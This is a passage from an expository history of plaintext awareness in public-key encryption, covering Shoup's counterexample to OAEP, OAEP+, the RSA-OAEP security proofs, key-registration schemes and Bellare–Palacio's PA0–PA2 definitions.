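where ℓ is the length of the hash output in bits and Γ is the largest number of hash values that would count as a match for any one input. With 256-bit outputs and one possible match, this is less than 2^−124.

They apply this to the Fujisaki–Okamoto transformation, which strengthens an encryption scheme by having the sender derive the encryption coins from a hash H(x) of the message x. The ciphertext depends only on the public key, x and H(x), so a search of the database can answer decryption queries. Two earlier proofs, one of them Zhandry's, had the same gap, because they relied on measurements of this kind without working out how much the measurements disturbed the oracle.

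The compressed oracle doesn't settle the security of the Fischlin transform as directly. The transform produces non-interactive proofs of knowledge by making the prover find several acceptable transcripts, so that an extractor can recover the secret from the prover's hash queries. Sharma and Majenz, in *Security of the Fischlin Transform in the Quantum Random Oracle Model*, prove that extraction from a single run still works against quantum adversaries. They say the question had stayed open because the likelihood of query transcripts was hard to reason about, even with Zhandry's compressed oracle.

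An earlier proof for OAEP by Targhi and Unruh added an extra hash of s and t to each ciphertext so that the extractor could recover them. Ebrahimi's *Post-quantum Security of Plain OAEP Transform* (2022) removed the need for this hash. Its proof replaces the decryption oracle with a search through two quantum databases, one for G and one for H. The search looks for the same matching pair as the 1994 extractor, copies out the message and is then undone. The proof shows that OAEP is IND-CCA2 secure even against an attacker that submits ciphertexts in superposition, provided that no quantum algorithm can recover s from f(s ‖ t). This assumption is stronger than assuming that f is hard to invert. The theorem is about secrecy and does not give a quantum version of the 1998 definition.

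Ebrahimi's proof puts a price on reading the database. One step asks whether any entry for H leads to a message with the required zeros at the end, and up to 2^n hash values can pass that test for a single s, where n is the length of the message. The bound on the disturbance per decryption query is therefore

2^((n − k0)/2 + 7/2),

where k0 is the length of the random string r. In the 1994 sample version with RSA, the message has at least 192 bits and r has 128, so this is at least 2^35. A bound above 1 says nothing about a probability. (A quantum computer could break RSA anyway, so these sizes only illustrate the formula.) To bring the bound down to 2^−60, r has to be 127 bits longer than the message, so the ciphertext is more than twice as long as the message. Bellare and Rogaway had designed OAEP to avoid that kind of overhead.

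The long random string seems to be a requirement of Ebrahimi's proof and not of OAEP itself. In the preprint *New Proof for Plain OAEP*, Liao, Ge and colleagues (2025) report a proof of the same kind of security without Ebrahimi's length restrictions. Their proof also avoids a term that Ebrahimi needed to account for the chance that a quantum adversary finds two inputs with the same hash value.

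## Shoup's counterexample: a scheme believed to be aware, 2001

Bellare and colleagues corrected the definition of plaintext awareness in 1998 and listed OAEP, without proof, among the schemes that meet it. Shoup found it unclear whether they meant the 1994 definition or their own, and noted that they proved nothing new about OAEP in either case. Pointcheval, one of the four authors, conceded in 2002 that nobody had built an extractor for OAEP that met the new definition.

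Cryptographers had proved that OAEP has the 1994 property and that the 1998 property implies IND-CCA2 security. Because both properties were called plaintext awareness, it was easy to combine the two results and conclude, without proof, that OAEP is IND-CCA2 secure.

The mistake mattered because OAEP had entered the RSA standard before Shoup objected. Bleichenbacher broke the older RSA format in 1998, and by Pointcheval's account OAEP was then the only efficient RSA scheme with a security proof. In October of that year, Kaliski and Staddon (1998) specified OAEP in version 2.0 of the standard, *PKCS #1*, and wrote that chosen-ciphertext attacks are ineffective against a plaintext-aware scheme such as OAEP. Shoup circulated his objection in 2000 and published it in 2001, seven years after the original claim.

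### Where the argument breaks

The 1994 extractor rejects any ciphertext whose random string r is missing from the log of G, on the grounds that the required zeros would then appear only by luck. But an attacker who holds a target ciphertext can exploit the r its sender used without knowing its value. The sender computed s by XORing G(r) with the message followed by k1 zeros, so the last k1 bits of s match those of G(r). Any other string that ends in the same k1 bits will also pass the check if the attacker can pair it with the same r.

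Shoup considers whether the extractor could allow for this. An attacker gains nothing by reusing s, since a new ciphertext with the same s must have a different t and therefore a different r, and the zeros will almost certainly be missing. The difficulty arises when the attacker reuses r. The extractor could answer correctly if it knew the target's r and s, but this would defeat the purpose of the proof, which is to use the attacker to find the input s ‖ t behind the target ciphertext. Anyone who has r and s can already compute that input.

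### The attack

Shoup's attack needs a trapdoor permutation f0 that is hard to invert but XOR-malleable. This means that anyone who has f0(t) and a string d can compute f0(t ⊕ d), at least with non-negligible probability, without learning t. From f0 he builds a larger permutation that leaves s readable:

f(s ‖ t) = s ‖ f0(t).

This f is still one-way, because inverting it requires inverting f0. It therefore satisfies the only condition that Bellare and Rogaway placed on f. Given a target ciphertext of an unknown message x, the attacker does the following:

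1. Read s from the front of the ciphertext.
2. Choose any non-zero string δ as long as the message, and compute s′ = s ⊕ (δ ‖ 00…0).
3. Query H at s and at s′, and compute d = H(s) ⊕ H(s′).
4. Use the malleability of f0 to turn f0(t) into f0(t′), where t′ = t ⊕ d.
5. Submit the new ciphertext, s′ ‖ f0(t′), for decryption.

The receiver inverts f, gets s′ and t′, and computes the random string as

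t′ ⊕ H(s′) = t ⊕ H(s) ⊕ H(s′) ⊕ H(s′) = t ⊕ H(s) = r.

The change to t has exactly cancelled the change in the hash of s. The receiver then removes the mask:

s′ ⊕ G(r) = s ⊕ G(r) ⊕ (δ ‖ 00…0) = (x ⊕ δ) ‖ 00…0.

The zeros are in place, so the receiver accepts the ciphertext and returns x ⊕ δ. The attacker XORs this with δ to recover x.

In the toy example from 1994, the message was 1011, with r = 010, G(010) = 011010, s = 110110, H(s) = 111 and t = 101. Suppose the attacker picks δ = 0001. Then s′ = 110110 ⊕ 000100 = 110010. If H(110010) = 011, then d = 111 ⊕ 011 = 100, and the attacker turns f0(101) into f0(001). The receiver computes 001 ⊕ 011 = 010, which is the original r, and then 110010 ⊕ 011010 = 101000. The last two bits are zeros and the message is 1010, which is 1011 ⊕ δ.

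The attacker queried H twice and never queried G, so the 1994 extractor has no pairs of G and H queries to try. It therefore rejects a ciphertext that the receiver accepts. Shoup wrote that the attacker was able to "hijack" G(r) from the encryption oracle.

The attacker knows exactly how the new message differs from the old one, but it doesn't know either message. A cleverer extractor would not help, for the same reason as with the doubled scheme. An eavesdropper could produce all of the extractor's input, run the extractor and read the message, which would contradict the fact that OAEP is IND-CPA secure for every one-way f. With this f, OAEP therefore meets the 1994 definition but fails the 1998 one.

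### What the counterexample rules out

The attack requires an XOR-malleable one-way trapdoor permutation, and Shoup did not know how to construct one. RSA comes close, because it is malleable under multiplication. With modulus 15 and exponent 3, for example, 2 encrypts to 8 and 4 encrypts to 4. Multiplying the two ciphertexts gives 32, which leaves remainder 2 modulo 15, and 2 is the encryption of 2 · 4 = 8. Shoup points out that one could change OAEP to mask r by multiplying it by H(s) modulo the RSA modulus N, instead of using XOR. The same attack breaks this variant if f leaves s readable and applies RSA only to t, even though one would expect any general proof for OAEP to carry over to the variant.

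He also proves, without needing a real example of an XOR-malleable permutation, that no black-box reduction can show OAEP is secure for every one-way trapdoor permutation f. Security proofs for schemes like OAEP are normally black-box reductions, which are efficient algorithms that invert f by running a successful attacker. The reduction may query the attacker and f but not look inside either, and it has to work for every attacker and every permutation, including ones that no real computer could run. Shoup describes a hypothetical world in which all algorithms can consult an additional function, and proves that XOR-malleable one-way trapdoor permutations exist there. A black-box reduction for OAEP would also work in that world, where it could use the attack above to invert one of these permutations efficiently. That is impossible because the permutations are one-way.

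Suppose an attacker can invert f, and does so to find s and t and produce the modified ciphertext. Someone who runs this attacker sees the ciphertext it submits and its queries to H, which are s and s′. With the sizes in the 1994 sample version, s gives them 384 of the 512 bits of the target's hidden input. The other 128 bits, t, never appear in the queries, and for a general permutation there is no easy way to compute them.

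The result does not rule out a proof that assumes more about f than that it is one-way, or one that uses the algebra of a particular function. Shoup stresses that he has no attack on RSA-OAEP, the version in the standards, and has only removed the reason people had for trusting it.

### OAEP+: tying the check to the randomness

Shoup's own reply was OAEP+, the variant with a hash in place of the zeros. The sender computes

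s = (G(r) ⊕ x) ‖ H′(r ‖ x),

where H′ is a third random oracle, and the rest of the scheme is unchanged. An attacker who keeps r and changes the message to x ⊕ δ now also has to supply H′(r ‖ (x ⊕ δ)). Nobody has queried H′ at that point, so without knowing r the attacker can only guess the value, and the guess is right with probability 2^−k1.

Both inputs to the hash are necessary. Shoup claimed in an early draft that hashing the message alone would also work, but Jean-Sébastien Coron pointed out the error. In the IND-CCA2 game, the attacker knows that the target ciphertext contains one of two messages. It can guess the first, compute the change that would turn that message and its hash into a third message and its hash, and apply that change to s. If the decryption oracle returns the third message, the guess was right. If the oracle rejects the modified ciphertext, the target almost certainly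 contains the other message.

For OAEP+, Shoup proves that an attacker's chance of guessing the message correctly exceeds one half by at most

Inv + (q_check + q)/2^k1 + (q + 1) · q_gen/2^k0,

where Inv is the probability that a related algorithm inverts f, q is the number of decryption queries, and q_check and q_gen count the queries to H′ and G. With k0 = k1 = 128, 2^60 queries to each hash function and 2^30 decryptions, the last two terms add up to about 2^−38. The extractor in this proof reads only the attacker's own queries, even after the target ciphertext arrives, and the bound on its errors does not depend on f being hard to invert.

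### Why RSA escapes

RSA-OAEP turned out to be secure for a reason its designers had not relied on. Shoup found the first case himself, for RSA with exponent 3. Given s, the only unknown in the ciphertext equation is t, which is small compared with the modulus N. An algorithm by Don Coppersmith, which he had seen as a reason to avoid exponent 3, finds such an unknown if it is smaller than N^(1/e), where e is the exponent. For a 1024-bit modulus and e = 3, it can recover a t of up to 341 bits, and the 1994 sample version uses 128. The extractor can try every s in the log of H and doesn't need the log of G.

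With the popular exponent 65,537, the method would recover less than one bit. A comment in the source code of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, obscured this limit. In a copy hosted by ETSI, a European standards body, the comment gives the condition as 160 < log2(N/e), but Shoup's argument requires 160 < log2(N)/e. A 1024-bit modulus with exponent 65,537 easily meets the comment's condition but falls far short of Shoup's.

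Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues proved RSA–OAEP secure for all exponents in *RSA–OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (2004), after presenting a first version in 2001. They noticed that the attacker in the counterexample has to query H at the target's s. Until it does, H(s) is random to the attacker, and so is r = t ⊕ H(s), so a new ciphertext will reuse r only with probability 2^−k0. Once it does, anyone running the attacker can find s in the log of its queries.

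This suggests a stronger assumption about f. A permutation is one-way if nobody can efficiently compute s and t from f(s ‖ t). It is partial-domain one-way if nobody can efficiently compute even s. Shoup's permutation is one-way but not partial-domain one-way, because it prints s at the front of the ciphertext. Fujisaki and colleagues prove that OAEP is IND-CCA2 secure in the random oracle model for every partial-domain one-way f. If an attacker has advantage ε, the target's s appears among its queries to H with probability at least

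ε/2 − (q · q_gen + q + q_gen)/2^k0 − q/2^k1.

Their extractor searches the log as the 1994 one does, but its accuracy depends on a computational assumption. It is guaranteed to be almost always right only against an attacker who cannot find the target's s. The proof also uses a restricted form of the 1998 definition, in which the attacker receives only one ciphertext from someone else. This form is enough for IND-CCA2 security.

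For RSA, the stronger assumption follows from the ordinary one. Suppose an algorithm recovers only the leading part of a number from its RSA encryption. Fujisaki and colleagues run the algorithm on the target ciphertext, then multiply the ciphertext by the encryption of a random number α and run it again. The second hidden number is α times the first, modulo N, which is enough to recover the missing parts of both.

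Suppose N = 3233 and we know all but the last digit of a hidden number, 123_. With α = 777, the algorithm gives the second number, 777 times the first modulo N, as 185_. Of the ten candidates for the first number, only 1234 fits, since 777 · 1234 leaves remainder 1850. With 128 missing bits there are far too many candidates to try, but a standard technique for finding short vectors in a lattice solves the equation quickly. It works for nearly every α if the modulus is more than twice as long as t. The security proof for RSA-OAEP therefore relies on the same malleability that would break the multiplicative variant of OAEP.

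### How much the proof guarantees

The method needs the algorithm to succeed twice, so it squares the probability of success. It turns an attacker with advantage ε against RSA-OAEP into an RSA inverter that succeeds with probability about ε²/4. If ε is 2^−20, or about one in a million, the inverter succeeds about once in four trillion attempts.

The running time is a bigger problem. The attacker's log of H contains many strings, and nothing marks the right one, so the inverter has to try every pair of entries from the two runs. Fujisaki and colleagues bound its time by

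2t + q_hash · (q_hash + 2 · q_gen) · O(k³),

where t here is the attacker's running time and k is the length of the modulus. With 2^60 queries to each hash function and a 1024-bit modulus, this comes to roughly 2^150 steps if we ignore the constant. Factoring the modulus takes far less work, so an inverter this slow contradicts nothing that anyone believes about RSA. Pointcheval concludes that the proof is meaningful only for moduli longer than 4096 bits, and that for 1024 bits it guarantees a security level of just 2^40. He adds that this does not mean that an attack of that cost exists, only that the proof cannot exclude one.

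Boldyreva (2009), in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP*, traces the loss mainly to the step from partial to full inversion of RSA. She considers a modulus four times as long impractical because it makes decryption about 64 times slower. The guarantee is even weaker against an attacker who collects many ciphertexts, because the general bound worsens in proportion to their number.

Boldyreva recommends applying RSA only to s, or part of it, and sending t in the clear, as Kobara and Imai had proposed earlier. Shoup's permutation does the reverse, hiding t and exposing s, which OAEP's security depends on hiding. With the recommended change, anyone with the attacker's log can test each candidate s by encrypting it and comparing the result with the target, without searching through pairs. She proves that the resulting bound is tight and does not worsen as the attacker sees more ciphertexts.

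The standards kept the original design. Version 2.2 of the RSA standard, *PKCS #1 v2.2* (Moriarty, 2016), still specifies RSA-OAEP. A draft, *Implementation Guidance for the PKCS #1 RSA Cryptography Specification* (Kario, 2026), would deprecate the older format that Bleichenbacher attacked.

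## Making senders prove knowledge in advance: key registration, 2003

The 1994 and 1998 definitions both depend on a log of hash queries, so neither works without random oracles. In *Plaintext Awareness via Key Registration*, Herzog, Liskov and Micali (2003) replaced the log with key registration. They observe that a random oracle is in effect a trusted third party. To get a hash value, an adversary has to give the oracle the whole input, which discloses part of what the adversary is doing.

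A real hash function does not force such disclosure. Running an oracle on a server would, but Herzog (2004) points out in *Computational Soundness for Standard Assumptions of Formal Cryptography* that everyone would then have to contact the server for each encryption and decryption. Secrecy would also depend on the server's honesty and the privacy of the connection.

Herzog and his co-authors instead use a third party that each sender contacts once, to register a key. Cryptographic schemes often establish a property during a set-up phase so that it is available later. For example, two people who want to communicate secretly can first exchange a secret key. Here, senders who are supposed to know their plaintexts first prove that they know a secret key.

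### Encrypting to oneself

In ordinary public-key encryption, only the receiver needs keys. In this scheme, the sender also has a public key and a secret key. The scheme can use any IND-CPA secure encryption method, and it works as follows:

1. **Receiver's keys.** The receiver generates two key pairs, (e1, d1) and (e2, d2), picks a random string σ, and publishes e1, e2 and σ.
2. **Registration.** The sender generates a third pair, (e3, d3), and gives the registration authority an interactive proof that it knows d3. The proof is zero-knowledge, so the authority learns nothing about d3. If the proof succeeds, the authority registers e3 as the sender's public key.
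3. **Encryption.** The sender encrypts the message three times, under e1, e2 and e3, to get c1, c2 and c3. It adds a non-interactive proof π, based on σ, that all three contain the same message, and sends (c1, c2, c3, π).
4. **Decryption.** The receiver checks that the ciphertext came from whoever registered e3 and that π is valid. If so, it decrypts c1 with d1, and otherwise it rejects.

Without c3, this is essentially an earlier scheme by Amit Sahai. The extractor uses c3, but the sender has no practical use for it because the sender already has the message.

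The extractor has a record of the adversary's registration, including the adversary's coins. It repeatedly restarts a copy of the adversary from the same point in the registration proof, asking different questions each time, as in the square-root protocol, until the answers yield d3. It then checks π and decrypts c3. If π is valid, c1 and c3 contain the same message, so the extractor's answer matches the receiver's.

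Key registration avoids the problems that keep ordinary proofs of knowledge from meeting the 1998 definition. The interaction happens before any ciphertext exists, and the extractor doesn't need to control σ, because π only has to show that the three messages are equal.

### What the extractor sees

Herzog and colleagues require four things of a scheme. Honest registration must almost always succeed, and honest encryption must almost always decrypt correctly. The scheme must be IND-CCA2 secure between an honest sender and an honest receiver, even if the adversary controls the authority. The last requirement is plaintext awareness, which assumes an honest authority and uses this experiment:

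1. The receiver generates its keys.
2. A player X, who is either the adversary or an honest user, registers a key e_X.
3. The challenger copies the adversary's history h, which contains every coin flip, input and message so far. If an honest user registered the key, h is empty.
4. The adversary, which has a decryption oracle, outputs a ciphertext c in X's name.
5. The extractor S_X receives h, c, e_X and the receiver's public key e_r.

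The scheme is plaintext aware if every adversary has an efficient extractor for which

Pr[S_X(h, c, e_r, e_X) = D(c, d_r, e_X)] ≥ 1 − ν(k),

where D is the decryption algorithm, d_r is the receiver's secret key and ν is negligible. Herzog adds that a universal extractor would also work for this scheme if it received the adversary's program along with h. When X is an honest user, the extractor simply rejects everything, because the receiver checks where each ciphertext came from and the adversary can't send one in someone else's name.

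The history h ends before the adversary starts to make c, so the extractor doesn't see how the adversary makes it, as it would with a log of hash queries. The extractor can still recover every message that the adversary later sends under its registered key. The adversary proves once that it knows d3, and π ensures that d3 reveals the message in each new ciphertext.

This changes what "knows" means. Suppose Mallory registers a key, a friend encrypts a message using Mallory's public key and the receiver's, and Mallory forwards the ciphertext unread. The friend's hash queries are not in Mallory's log, so under the 1994 approach Mallory does not know the message. Under the registration definition Mallory does know it, because d3 opens c3. If Mallory had deleted d3 after registering, the extractor would still succeed, although Mallory could no longer read the message. The definition excludes this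 case by assuming the adversary never erases anything.

Like the 1994 definition, the 2003 one did not let the adversary receive ciphertexts from other people. Herzog corrected this omission in his 2004 thesis. He thought an encryption oracle was not enough, because an adversary that never forgets knows every message it submits to one. In a real protocol, the adversary might receive an encryption of a message it could not have produced, such as the solution to a hard puzzle. Herzog added an "ally", an efficient algorithm that reads the adversary's history, chooses a message and gives the adversary an encryption of it. The adversary may not output a ciphertext it got from the ally.

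The thesis also has the sender sign each ciphertext, whereas the 2003 version relied on a channel that identified the sender. If the adversary could replace the signature on an ally's ciphertext with another valid one, the result would count as new, and the receiver would accept it but the extractor would reject it. Herzog wants each string to have only one valid signature under a given key, but his formal definition requires only that the signing algorithm be deterministic, which doesn't guarantee this. For example, if the verifier ignored the last bit of the signature, anyone could flip that bit and get a second valid signature.

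### If the authority is dishonest

A dishonest authority can destroy plaintext awareness by accepting a key without a proof, because the extractor then has no proof to rewind. But the authority can't read messages between honest users, even if it works with the attacker. Anyone who doesn't need plaintext awareness can use an unregistered key and still have IND-CCA2 security.

The proof has to show that c3, the extra copy of the message, doesn't help an attacker. Suppose an attacker can tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains with probability ½ + ε, where ε = 0.1. Now give it a ciphertext in which c1 and c2 contain one message, c3 contains the other, and π is a convincing fake. Let x be the probability that the attacker names the message in c1 and c2.

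Herzog and colleagues build an algorithm that uses this attacker against the underlying encryption scheme and guesses correctly with probability

7/16 + (ε + x)/8.

If x is 0.6, the algorithm is right with probability 0.525, which is better than chance. If x is 0.4, that probability is exactly one half, and the algorithm is useless. But in that case the attacker names the message in c3 60% of the time, so a second algorithm can replace c3 with the target ciphertext and be right 60% of the time. Either way, the attacker breaks a scheme that was supposed to be secure.

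The encryption and both kinds of proof can be built from any trapdoor permutation. The non-interactive proofs must also be non-malleable, so that nobody can turn proofs they have seen into a proof of a false statement. Registration must run from start to finish without interference, as if the user had come in person. Otherwise, an attacker could relay the authority's questions to an honest user and register that user's key as its own.

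### Attackers who can only use what they have

By 2003, IND-CCA2 secure schemes without random oracles already existed, so plaintext awareness needed another use. Herzog and colleagues found one in protocol analysis, where the standard method relied on an assumption about attackers that nobody had justified.

Herzog illustrates the method with a protocol that Needham and Schroeder proposed in 1978. Alice and Bob want to confirm each other's identity using two fresh random numbers, N1 and N2. Writing {m}_B for an encryption of m under Bob's public key, the protocol is:

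1. Alice sends Bob {Alice, N1}_B.
2. Bob sends Alice {N1, N2}_A.
3. Alice sends Bob {N2}_B.

Seventeen years later, Gavin Lowe found an attack. Suppose Alice starts the protocol with Mallory, a dishonest merchant, and Bob is Alice's bank. Mallory decrypts Alice's first message, encrypts it again for Bob and forwards Bob's reply to Alice. Alice thinks the reply is from Mallory, so she decrypts it and sends N2 back to Mallory, who can now complete the protocol with Bob while posing as Alice. Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to the second message, making it {Bob, N1, N2}_A. Alice expects Mallory's name there, so she stops when she sees Bob's.

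Lowe proved that the repair works in the Dolev–Yao model, in which the attacker controls the network but can only join messages, split them, encrypt them with public keys and decrypt them with keys it has. The closure of a set of messages S is everything the attacker can build from S in this way. The model is simple enough for computers to check many protocols automatically, but a real attacker can run any program.

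Lowe's repair can fail if the encryption scheme is malleable. Mallory may be able to turn {Bob, N1, N2}_A into {Mallory, N1, N2}_A by changing only the name, and the old attack then works again. This is impossible in the Dolev–Yao model because Mallory doesn't have N2, and plaintext-aware encryption makes it infeasible because anyone who can produce the altered ciphertext must know N2.

Herzog and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the encryption is plaintext aware and an honest authority has registered all the keys, an efficient attacker that sees S has only a negligible chance of producing any particular message outside the closure of S.

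The proof takes M apart. If M is two messages joined together, the attacker can split them, and if it is a ciphertext, the extractor recovers its contents. At least one part must lie outside the closure, since otherwise the attacker could have built M from the parts. Repeating this step leads to a single random number or secret key outside the closure, so the attacker must have guessed a random value or broken the encryption. The theorem excludes sets of messages in which keys encrypt each other in a circle, such as Alice's secret key under Bob's public key and Bob's under Alice's.

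The 2003 paper called this the first natural application of plaintext awareness, but left open whether a weaker property would do. In his thesis, Herzog showed that IND-CCA2 security is enough, since the decryption oracle can open the ciphertexts in place of the extractor. The application that motivated the registration model therefore didn't need plaintext awareness. IND-CCA2 security even gives a stronger guarantee, covering any message outside the closure that the attacker might choose, provided that the set of possible random numbers and keys is limited or the attacker has to identify the message it has produced. Micciancio and Warinschi justified Dolev–Yao proofs differently, by comparing whole runs of a protocol, whereas Herzog considered one message at a time.

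### A cheaper construction, and what registration costs

Herzog and colleagues concede that their construction is inefficient, but attribute this to its generality rather than to the registration model. Chow, Franklin and Zhang later supported this view with a more efficient construction in *Practical Dual-Receiver Encryption*. Dual-receiver encryption produces a single ciphertext that two people can each decrypt with their own secret key. If the sender is one of the two, the sender can decrypt the ciphertext without a separate c3.

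The basic idea uses a pairing, a map e for which e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab). Suppose the two public keys are X = g^x and Y = g^y. The sender picks a random r, sends g^r and masks the message with e(X, Y)^r. The owner of x can compute the mask as e(g^r, Y)^x, and the owner of y as e(g^r, X)^y. Both equal e(g, g)^(xyr), so both owners recover the same message.

This agreement must hold even when the sender cheats, which Chow and colleagues call soundness. If a sender could make a ciphertext that gave the two owners different messages, the extractor would recover the wrong one. Soundness replaces π, so encryption needs no general non-interactive proof. They say a dual-receiver scheme using the most efficient such proofs available would need nearly a hundred group elements. Their own schemes are about as efficient as the best ordinary public-key encryption and are secure under a standard assumption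 about pairings, without random oracles. To register, the sender only has to run two standard four-round proofs that it knows a discrete logarithm.

The more efficient construction does not help senders who want to stay anonymous, because anyone can link the messages sent under one key. A sender can register several keys, and Herzog notes that registration need not reveal the sender's name. Herzog and colleagues see the link to a sender as an opportunity, because in protocol analysis the receiver usually needs to know who sent a message.

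Registration also gives up a main convenience of public-key encryption, that a stranger with no keys can send someone a secret message. Birkett (2010), in *On Plaintext-Aware Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, credits Bellare and Palacio with the first standard-model definition. That credit is accurate only for schemes without registration. In their definition, the extractor reads the adversary's coins, and senders don't need keys.

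## Reading the adversary's coins: Bellare and Palacio's definitions, 2004

Bellare and Palacio presented their definitions at Asiacrypt in 2004. Instead of the log of hash queries, they gave the extractor the adversary's random coins, as Bellare and Rogaway had suggested ten years earlier. With the coins, an extractor can replay the adversary's run and trace how it made each ciphertext. Birkett and Dent compare the extractor to a spy on the adversary's shoulder. The spy sees the message if the adversary encrypts it in the ordinary way. Otherwise, the spy has to work out what the resulting string contains, or that it is invalid.

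Bellare and Palacio also changed what counts as success. The extractor's output no longer has to match the true decryption, as it did in earlier definitions. Instead, the extractor succeeds if no one can tell that it has replaced the decryption oracle.

### A real oracle and a fake one

There are three definitions, PA0, PA1 and PA2, in increasing order of strength. PA1 is the easiest to explain first. It compares two games, and in both a challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the public key to a ciphertext creator A. The creator draws its coins, submits ciphertexts for decryption one after another, and finally outputs a string x. The games differ only in who answers:

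- **Real game:** the decryption algorithm answers, using the secret key.
- **Fake game:** the plaintext extractor A* answers. It receives the public key, the ciphertext and A's coins, and it remembers earlier queries.

Another algorithm, the distinguisher D, then reads x and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is

|Pr[D outputs 1 after the real game] − Pr[D outputs 1 after the fake game]|.

A scheme is PA1 if every efficient creator A has an efficient extractor A* for which every efficient distinguisher D has a negligible advantage. The creator can put anything it has seen into its output x, including the answers and its own coins. If it encrypts "hello" and the extractor returns something else, the creator can copy the wrong answer into x, and D can detect the error.

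PA0 uses the same games but allows the creator only one decryption query, as the 1994 definition does. PA2 also gives the creator ciphertexts that it did not make.

The extractor has an advantage over a spy, who sees only what has already happened. It holds all of A's coins from the start, and in PA1 nothing else enters A's run except the extractor's own answers. Birkett points out that the extractor can therefore predict what A would do after any given answer, and could choose its answer accordingly.

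### An extractor for each creator

The 1998 definition requires one extractor that works for every creator. Under the 2004 definitions, each creator has its own extractor, which may depend on the creator's program. Teranishi and Ogata, in *Relationship between Standard Model Plaintext Awareness and Message Hiding*, write the requirement for PA2 as ∀A ∃K ∀P, where A is the creator, K is the extractor, and P is an algorithm that PA2 adds.

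This change avoids the argument that ruled out universal extractors without random oracles. That argument relied on creators that XOR their coins with a fixed string s, which a universal extractor doesn't have. An extractor for a particular creator can have s written into it, so it can XOR the coins with s, repeat the encryption and output the message. It can't have the secret key written into it, because the challenger generates new keys for each run.

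The drawback is that the 2004 definitions require a suitable extractor A* to exist for each adversary A, but give no method for constructing A* from A. The universal extractor for OAEP, by contrast, is a short program that anyone can write down and run. Existence is enough for a security proof, because if an attacker with a decryption oracle exists, then so does its extractor, and the two together form an attacker that needs no oracle. However, someone who has the original attacker may not be able to construct the new one.

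### Ciphertexts from a plaintext creator

PA1 has the same gap as the 1994 definition, because the creator receives no ciphertexts from anyone else. The 1998 encryption oracle doesn't close this gap, because it relied on hiding the adversary's messages from the extractor, and an extractor that replays the creator obtains every message the creator submits for encryption.

Birkett considers a version of PA2 with an encryption oracle and finds it too weak, since a scheme can satisfy it and be IND-CPA secure without being IND-CCA2 secure. For example, a secure scheme can be modified so that encryption puts a 0 bit in front of each ciphertext and decryption ignores that bit. An attacker can flip the bit in the challenge ciphertext and have the result decrypted, so the modified scheme isn't IND-CCA2 secure. But the extractor can still return the right message for the flipped ciphertext, because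 it can replay the creator and find the message that the creator sent to the encryption oracle.

Bellare and Palacio therefore put a plaintext creator, P, between the ciphertext creator, A, and the encryption. A sends P a request, and P chooses a message, which may depend on the request and on P's own coins. The challenger encrypts the message and gives the ciphertext to A, which may not submit it for decryption. The extractor is given the ciphertexts that A has received, but not P's coins. In PA2, each A must have a single extractor that works for every P.

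P can be any efficient algorithm with a memory, which makes PA2 awkward to work with. Birkett and Dent originally claimed that a single P was enough to prove IND-CCA2 security. This P receives two messages, flips a coin and from then on always chooses the first or always the second. They later found that the scheme with the extra bit refutes their claim. Given a flipped ciphertext, the extractor replays A to recover both messages, flips its own coin and returns one of them. It is wrong half the time, but nobody can tell, because the real oracle would also return one of the two at random and the ciphertext doesn't reveal which one it contains.

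Their correction uses two plaintext creators, one that always chooses the first message and one that always chooses the second, and requires the same extractor to work with both. An extractor that guesses is now detectable, because when the creator always chooses the first message, the real oracle never returns the second.

### From the games to chosen-ciphertext security

Together with IND-CPA security, PA1 gives IND-CCA1 security and PA2 gives IND-CCA2 security. Birkett calls the PA2 result the fundamental theorem of plaintext awareness because it was the reason for studying the subject. The games allow many decryption queries, so the proof doesn't need the chain of adversaries used in 1998.

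To prove the result for PA2, we treat an IND-CCA2 attacker as a ciphertext creator. It sends its two messages to P, receives the challenge ciphertext and outputs its guess. If P always chooses the first message, the real game is the IND-CCA2 game in which the challenge encrypts that message, and likewise for the second. The fake games don't use the secret key, so they are IND-CPA attacks by someone who runs both the attacker and its extractor.

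For example, suppose the attacker answers "second" 80% of the time when the challenge contains the second message and 30% of the time when it contains the first, so its advantage is 0.5. If replacing the oracle with the extractor changes each probability by at most 0.01, the IND-CPA attack has an advantage of at least 0.48, so the scheme is not IND-CPA secure. The extractor has to be the same for both versions of P because the IND-CPA attacker doesn't know which message is in the challenge.

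An IND-CCA1 attacker makes all its decryption queries before it receives the challenge, so the proof for PA1 doesn't need a plaintext creator. The ciphertext creator runs the first half of the attack and outputs the two messages along with the attacker's notes. The distinguisher encrypts one of the messages, chosen at random, then runs the second half of the attack and checks whether the guess is right. If the attacker did noticeably worse with the extractor than with the real decryption oracle, the distinguisher could tell the two apart.

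| | Decryption queries | Ciphertexts from others | Extractor's view | With IND-CPA, implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA0 | one | no | public key, ciphertext, creator's coins | IND-CCA1 against attackers with one query |
| PA1 | many | no | the same | IND-CCA1 |
| PA2 | many | yes | the same, and the ciphertexts received | IND-CCA2 |

Teranishi and Ogata later showed that the security condition required alongside PA2 can be weakened to one-wayness, meaning that nobody can recover a random message from its ciphertext. Some such condition is necessary because a scheme that sends the message unencrypted is PA2, since its extractor can just read the ciphertext.

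Their proof uses any leak as a communication channel. Suppose an eavesdropper can tell, at least slightly better than by chance, which of two messages a ciphertext contains. P can then send A a bit by choosing one of the two messages, and repeat the bit until A is nearly certain of it. P uses this channel to send A a ciphertext that P made privately. Because that ciphertext did not come from the encryption oracle, A may submit it for decryption. A can then pass the answer back to P, which can compare it with the original message and report through the same channel whether it was correct. The extractor therefore has to find the message without any record of how P made the ciphertext. An extractor that could do this could decrypt anyone's ciphertexts, so the scheme would not be one-way.

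This result has an inconvenient consequence. Ordinary encryption reveals roughly how long the message is, and IND-CPA security allows this because the attacker's two messages must have equal length. But P can use length as its channel, with a short message for 0 and a long one for 1. Birkett concludes that an encryption scheme that accepts arbitrarily long messages can't be PA2. (The unencrypted "scheme" escapes this only because it hides nothing.)

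### Convincing answers and correct ones

The definition has three versions of different strengths. The perfect version requires the creator's output to have exactly the same distribution in both games. The statistical version allows the distributions to differ by a negligible amount. The computational version, described above, requires only that no efficient distinguisher can tell them apart. It is the weakest of the three, but it is enough for the results on chosen-ciphertext security.

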